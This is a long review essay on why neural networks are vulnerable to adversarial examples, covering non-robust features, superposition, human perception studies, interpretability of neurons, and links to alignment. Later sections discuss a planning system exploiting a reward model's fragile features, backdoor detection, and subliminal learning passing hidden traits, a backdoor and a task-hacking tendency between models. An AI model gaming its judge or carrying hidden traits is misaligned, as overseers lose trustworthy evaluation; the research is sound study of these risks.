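Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis, of the interpretability company Goodfire, look for the cause inside the network. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), a feature is a direction in the network's internal activations, rather than any function of the input. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles and the features interfere with one another.

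Three features in a two-dimensional layer, for instance, might point 120 degrees apart. Turning one up by 1 then changes the reading of each of the others by -0.5. This does little harm in practice because most features are absent from most images and the network can learn to ignore small false readings. But an attacker can make the small readings add up. Suppose a target feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others, and the attacker may change every feature by at most 0.1. Changing the target directly raises its reading by 0.1. Changing the other 50 as well raises it by another 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5.

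Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on a toy model trained to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by varying how often each feature was present, since a network can pack rare features more tightly. More superposition generally made the model easier to attack, though vulnerability dipped where features were arranged in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

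Gorton and Lewis also studied a real network, the image classifier ResNet18, using versions that other researchers had trained against attacks of different sizes. They could not measure superposition directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately in more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis read as a sign of less superposition. PGD images activated an average of 351 features in the last stage, compared with 126 for clean images.

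They say they had no way to vary superposition in a real network and measure the effect on its robustness. So the ResNet18 results cannot show whether superposition causes any of the vulnerability, let alone how much. Robust networks may have fewer features to store, in which case lower superposition would be a by-product of robustness.

Adam Elimadi, an independent researcher, combines the superposition account with Ilyas's in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026). Elimadi argues that adversarial training makes a model abandon non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack in. Elimadi used the same toy model but multiplied 30 features by 6 to make them strong and 70 by 0.2 to make them weak. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity, while standard training dropped none at the two sparsest levels.

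The mechanism is plausible, but the setup nearly guarantees the result. Elimadi lets the attacker change an input by a tenth of the average input's length, or roughly 1 with these settings. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attack can overwhelm it. The model also reconstructs its input rather than predicting labels, so "non-robust" here just means small. Elimadi acknowledges that the match with Ilyas's categories is approximate.

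Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition could also explain why networks learn from wrong-looking labels, because the perturbations encode interfering combinations of useful circuits, but they don't test this. If a "cat" perturbation contained only unrelated features that happen to overlap with "cat", a new network would learn those features and do badly on real cats.

A result by Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, points to a way out. They derive the best attack on a simple linear network that has to squeeze many classes through a narrow layer. To move the answer from class $j$ to class $k$, the attacker should change the evidence for each class $i$ in proportion to

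$$w_i\cdot(w_k-w_j),$$

where $w_i$ is the direction that stands for class $i$. Unrelated classes matter only because their directions overlap with $w_k$ or $w_j$. But the formula applies to class $k$ as well, so the perturbation normally includes some real evidence for the attacker's class. A new network could learn from that part.

PGD found nearly the same attacks as the formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. Stevinson and colleagues also propose that attacks transfer between networks because correlations in the data influence how a network arranges its features, so networks trained on similar data arrange them similarly. As the arrangements became more alike, the transfer rate in the synthetic task rose from 5% to 98%. They call superposition a sufficient cause of adversarial vulnerability but not a necessary one.

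### How invisible are the patterns?

Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as patterns that people cannot perceive, but several experiments suggest that people perceive some of them weakly.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people images for about 63 to 71 milliseconds each. They had designed the perturbations to fool ten networks at once, each fitted with a layer that imitates the blur of the eye. People made more mistakes on these images than on images with the same perturbation turned upside down, so noise alone did not explain the mistakes. In a second test, where neither available answer was right, people chose the class the perturbation was designed to suggest more often than chance. But the changes, up to 32 on the 0–255 scale in the first test and 40 in the second, were large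 enough to notice.

Later work removed both the time limit and the large changes. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed people two versions of one photograph, each altered towards a different wrong class, and asked which looked more like one of those classes, for example a cat. Even when no colour value had changed by more than 2, people chose the version altered towards that class 52% of the time, a tiny but statistically reliable improvement on the 50% expected from guessing. A neural network that had played no part in making the images chose it 85.3% of the time.

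The evidence for other claims of agreement between people and machines is weaker. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, reported that people can anticipate the labels machines give to adversarial images. In one experiment with 48 possible labels, about 90% of participants beat chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that the average participant had agreed with the machine on only about 10% of the images, where chance was 2%. When they offered participants four labels that all suited an image's obvious colours and shapes, agreement was 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. However, many of the images were synthetic and resembled no object, so the results are only indirect evidence about faint changes to photographs.

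The perturbations may also be more meaningful than they look. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) used 270 networks to make 2,700 perturbations of each image, then averaged them. People who saw only the averaged perturbation named the original image's class 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. These attacks aimed to cause any wrong answer, and people usually recognised a negative of the object in the original photograph. Such attacks therefore weaken, among other things, features that people use too.

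Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, propose that many non-robust features are small pieces of meaningful patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. They took networks trained on the wrong-looking labels and tested them on robustified images, where only robust features should help. In the random version, the networks scored 21% to 23% on most of the CIFAR-10 tests, where guessing scores 10%. In the deterministic version, which guards against leaked robust features, they scored 11% to 14%. On nine ImageNet classes, networks in the deterministic version scored 22% to 24%, where guessing scores 11%. This is evidence of some overlap between robust and non-robust features, though the CIFAR-10 effect is small.

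In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), perturbations made with ordinary networks barely changed what people reported seeing, while perturbations made with adversarially trained networks, at ten times the size used in training, changed about 90% of reports. This fits Ilyas's view, because adversarially trained networks should share more features with people.

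"Imperceptible" is therefore too strong for non-robust features in general. It is safer to call them patterns that people would not use to name the object, because the definitions require only that the permitted changes not alter the label people give.

### Where the accounts conflict

Superposition and non-robust features can each make a network vulnerable without the other. The classifier with coordinates A and B has two features and two dimensions, so its features don't interfere with each other, yet an attack reduces its accuracy to zero. In Stevinson and colleagues' synthetic task, the attacks change the network's answer while the evidence in the input still favours the original class. The two accounts are compatible as long as neither is treated as the whole explanation. Gorton and Lewis take seriously the possibility that superposition is the primary explanation, which does conflict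 with the non-robust features account.

Testing a much larger network could help to decide between crowding and Ilyas's explanation. If crowding is the main problem, a network with room to store its features separately should be both accurate and hard to fool. If Ilyas is right, it would still use the faint patterns that make it easy to fool, because they would lower its error. But a larger network may also store more features, so researchers would need the control over superposition that Gorton and Lewis lacked.

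The dispute with Li and colleagues is partly about the word "useful" and partly about how to train models. They suggest adversarial training on several tasks at once, hoping that shortcuts for one task will not help with the others. Ilyas's view gives less reason to expect this to work if the same faint patterns help with all the tasks.

The human studies conflict with Ilyas's view only over what people can see. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute their result to subtle statistical regularities in natural images, which is close to how Ilyas and colleagues describe the features behind model failures. But Veerabadran and colleagues say these regularities affect people as well as networks.

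## Why he asks for human priors, and how this bears on alignment

### People decide what counts as robust

If networks fail because they use predictive patterns that people would not use, making them more accurate will not fix the problem. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that developers have to build a human prior, meaning a preference for robust features, into a network's architecture or training. A network cannot learn this preference from labelled photographs, because they do not show which changes people would ignore.

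The two-coordinate example shows why that missing information matters. Coordinate B, the faint texture, is non-robust when the attacker may shift it by 0.02 but robust when the limit is 0.005. Under the smaller limit, a classifier that uses only B keeps its full accuracy during an attack, so adversarial training would not push it to drop B, even though people still can't see B.

Adversarial training gives a model a prior by repeatedly flipping the fragile features, so that they stop predicting the label. In the Gaussian setting, adversarial training moved the learned geometry closer to the attacker's. Developers do something similar when they train on mirrored photographs, which teaches the network that mirroring an image doesn't change its label. In both cases, developers have to choose in advance which kinds of changes to make.

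Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer objected in Distill that researchers defined "robustness" too narrowly, since small pixel changes are a tiny part of what people want a network to withstand. They also showed that networks can learn to classify images from only the finest detail, which looks meaningless to people. Engstrom and colleagues agreed, and replied that other useful but incomprehensible features would further support their thesis. This reply defends their explanation of model failures, but it does less to support adversarial training as a remedy, because developers would have to anticipate each new kind of change. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, lists rotations, patches and single-pixel attacks as examples, and notes that increasing robustness to one kind can reduce robustness to another.

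Progress has been slow even on small pixel changes. The FAR.AI article cites a leading defence that scored 74% on clean ImageNet photographs and 43% when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 4/255. The show notes of Ilyas's MLST interview link to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), in which Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% under attack on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255. They forecast that accuracy would plateau near 90% with larger models and more data, and estimated that people would level off near 90% too, because some of the altered images no longer matched their original labels. So even the standard limit permits some changes that people think should matter.

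Perhaps larger models will acquire human preferences without anyone building them in. When an image has the shape of one object and the texture of another, people go by the shape about 96% of the time. Many earlier networks relied on texture, but a vision model with 22 billion parameters went by shape 87% of the time. It is disputed whether size caused this, since developers were also changing architectures and training data. A network that relies on shape may still respond to faint patterns.

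Ilyas found the same need for assumptions in work on backdoors. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), which he wrote with colleagues at MIT, shows that a defender who assumes nothing about the data cannot distinguish a planted pattern from a natural one, because both predict the label. The group's detection method assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training set.

### The interpretability dilemma

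Ilyas and colleagues also conclude that researchers who want explanations that are both understandable and faithful to the model must intervene during training. If an ordinary network relies on features that people can't understand, an explanation that includes those features won't fully make sense to a person, and one that omits them won't fully reflect how the network reached its answer. For the classifier that reads coordinate B, the explanation "this value is 0.01 above zero" is true but doesn't help a person understand the prediction. "It has a cat's ears" would be easier to understand, but it isn't why the classifier gave its answer.

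Recent work on individual neurons, the small units in a network, seems to challenge this. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable as they are. Part of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier. Researchers had once found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. After some improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, Cammarata found 99–100% of them easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes the earlier result to ordinary architectural problems rather than superposition. If that is right, it counts against superposition as the main cause of adversarial examples, which is a bigger problem for Gorton and Lewis than for Ilyas.

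It doesn't resolve the dilemma, though, because we can know when a neuron fires without knowing what makes it fire. Suppose a neuron fires whenever coordinate B is positive. It will fire for 99% of inputs in class +1 and 1% of those in class -1, so anyone who looks at the inputs that activate it will call it a clean detector of class +1. That description is accurate, but it doesn't mention B. A direct test would be to attack the improved InceptionV1 and see whether its car neurons fire on an image of a dog with a faint "car" perturbation. If they do, the label "car" leaves out a non-robust feature.

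The other findings concern language models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's fellows programme, studied what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron supplied the name "John" both for a question about who wrote one of the Gospels and for a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. An automated description of when that neuron fires did not mention "John".

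Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, come closer to measuring faithfulness. They had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in a language model, then used the descriptions to simulate what the neurons do. For strong activations, the simulations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neurons off. So a readable description can be largely but not completely faithful, which is easy to miss when the dilemma is posed as either-or. Whether the omissions matter depends on the purpose. An engineer looking for common mistakes may not need what the description omits, but an attacker may be able to exploit it.

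These language-model results are weak evidence about whether image classifiers use invisible textures. People invented words to carry meaning, so a neuron that promotes a word has a readable label, which a faint pattern of pixels lacks. The results do count against a broader claim that ordinary training always makes networks unreadable.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people currently understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. A complete explanation may also get longer as models grow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open language models need for each token, or piece of text, to keep their predictions almost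 unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

Some of Ilyas's later research explains a prediction differently, by tracing it to the training examples that most influenced it. People can look at those examples but may not see what the network learned from them. If a network is trained on the deterministic dataset, where dogs are labelled "frog", tracing its correct recognition of a frog could lead back to pictures that look like dogs.

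### Whether invisible patterns are worth keeping

A human prior can lower accuracy, as it did by nine points in the two-coordinate example. That loss may be acceptable for photographs of animals, since people's judgement defines the right answer. Some philosophers of science ask whether it would be acceptable in research, where nature defines the right answer. The AI system AlphaFold predicts protein folding better than the models scientists had built from principles they understood. It may do so partly by using patterns that are spread along the whole protein chain and that nobody can grasp. Removing such patterns because they are unintuitive would discard real knowledge.

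But a predictive pattern may also be an artefact that the instrument produces as it processes the signal. A passing train's horn seems to drop in pitch, and a listener who didn't know about the Doppler effect might think the horn itself had changed. Once scientists understood the effect, they could use it to measure speed. Until someone understands a network's patterns equally well, one safeguard is to check whether very different methods find the same ones. Non-robust features carry over between architectures, but Li and colleagues found that they carry over poorly between training methods.

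### A small-scale alignment problem

In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Ilyas* page, Ilyas calls the behaviour behind adversarial examples "a direct microcosm of the alignment problem". He says the classifiers' view of the data was perfectly valid but didn't align with the human perspective. A developer trains a classifier to make few errors on labelled images, and it does so using patterns the developer never had in mind. Similarly, an AI system trained to earn high ratings could earn them in a way nobody wanted.

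The analogy holds well for testing. The classifier that uses B scores higher on ordinary test data than the one that uses A, so a developer who trusts the test will choose the unintended solution, and a higher score on the same test would not reveal the problem.

It also holds when one AI system trains another. Developers often train a model to get high scores from a second, "reward" model that has learned to predict human approval. The FAR.AI article points out that this trains the first model to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so no human attacker is needed. Suppose the two-coordinate classifier judges plans, with +1 for good and -1 for bad, and the planning system can shift each coordinate by 0.02. If the judge relies on B, the system can get every bad plan approved. If the judge relies on A, only the 10% of bad plans that it would have approved anyway will pass. A judge that is right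 about almost all ordinary plans can still be a poor guide for a system that searches through enormous numbers of unusual ones.

Human priors are harder to apply to an AI system's plans than to photographs. People can agree that a tiny change to each pixel of a photograph should not alter its label. There is no comparable measure of distance between plans, and a capable system would not restrict itself to tiny changes. Developers could ask people to judge the unusual plans, but that would be slow and expensive, and people also make mistakes that a search could exploit. FAR.AI's researchers are therefore more enthusiastic about alignment methods that would still work if the helper models remained exploitable.

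An image classifier also has no goals. When it mislabels a picture, it does nothing further, whereas an agent can act on its mistake and base further decisions on it. And a system could recognise what people want without being motivated to do it, so better features would help only with the recognition.

Game-playing programs are a harder case for the analogy. In 2022, FAR.AI researchers and their colleagues trained an opponent for KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. The opponent was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it beat a superhuman version of the program 97% of the time. KataGo's objective was to win, so these losses were failures by its own standard rather than valid solutions that people disliked, and they look more like bugs than features. Part of Ilyas's explanation may still apply, since KataGo learned by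 playing against itself and may rarely have lost games in training because of this weakness. But it would then have needed stronger opponents in training, not a human prior.

### Hidden traits in training data

Language models provide a closer parallel to the experiment with wrong-looking labels. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues found that one model can pick up another's traits from data that seem unrelated to them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the set-up. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers. They train a "student" model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student may then answer "cat". According to the paper's title, the effect is an artifact of LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to a model instead of changing all its weights.

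Models from other families mostly don't learn from the numbers, though we would expect them to if the numbers contained something like non-robust features. Cloud and colleagues found that the teacher and student largely had to start from the same base model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) compares students from two families directly, using a million number sequences written by a Qwen model. A student built on the same Qwen model named cats in 57–80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in only a few percent, up from none in 1,000 before training. Each setting had only one training run, but smaller runs showed the same gap.

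*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a reason. A trait corresponds roughly to a direction in a model's internal activations, and part of that direction is specific to the model. Across ten traits, shifting a model's activations along its own direction for a trait made it better at predicting text it had written while showing that trait. The benefit was less reliable when a different model had written the text.

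Number sequences therefore look more like adversarial bugs than like Ilyas's features, since they carry information about the teacher but don't predict anything about cats. By contrast, *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes normal-looking prose passing on positive sentiment about New York City, Catholicism or Stalin between model families under some conditions. The most likely explanation is that the teacher's word choices contain faint cues that other models also recognise, which would make these cues much closer to non-robust features.

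In either case, reading the training data may not reveal the problem. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used a teacher model that favoured a particular animal to paraphrase text without changing its meaning. Training student models on the paraphrases raised their preference for the animal by up to 19 percentage points, and the effect appeared even when the text expressed dislike of the animal. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a backdoor and a tendency to hack in an agentic task also passed from teacher to student, although the results depended on the exact set-up.
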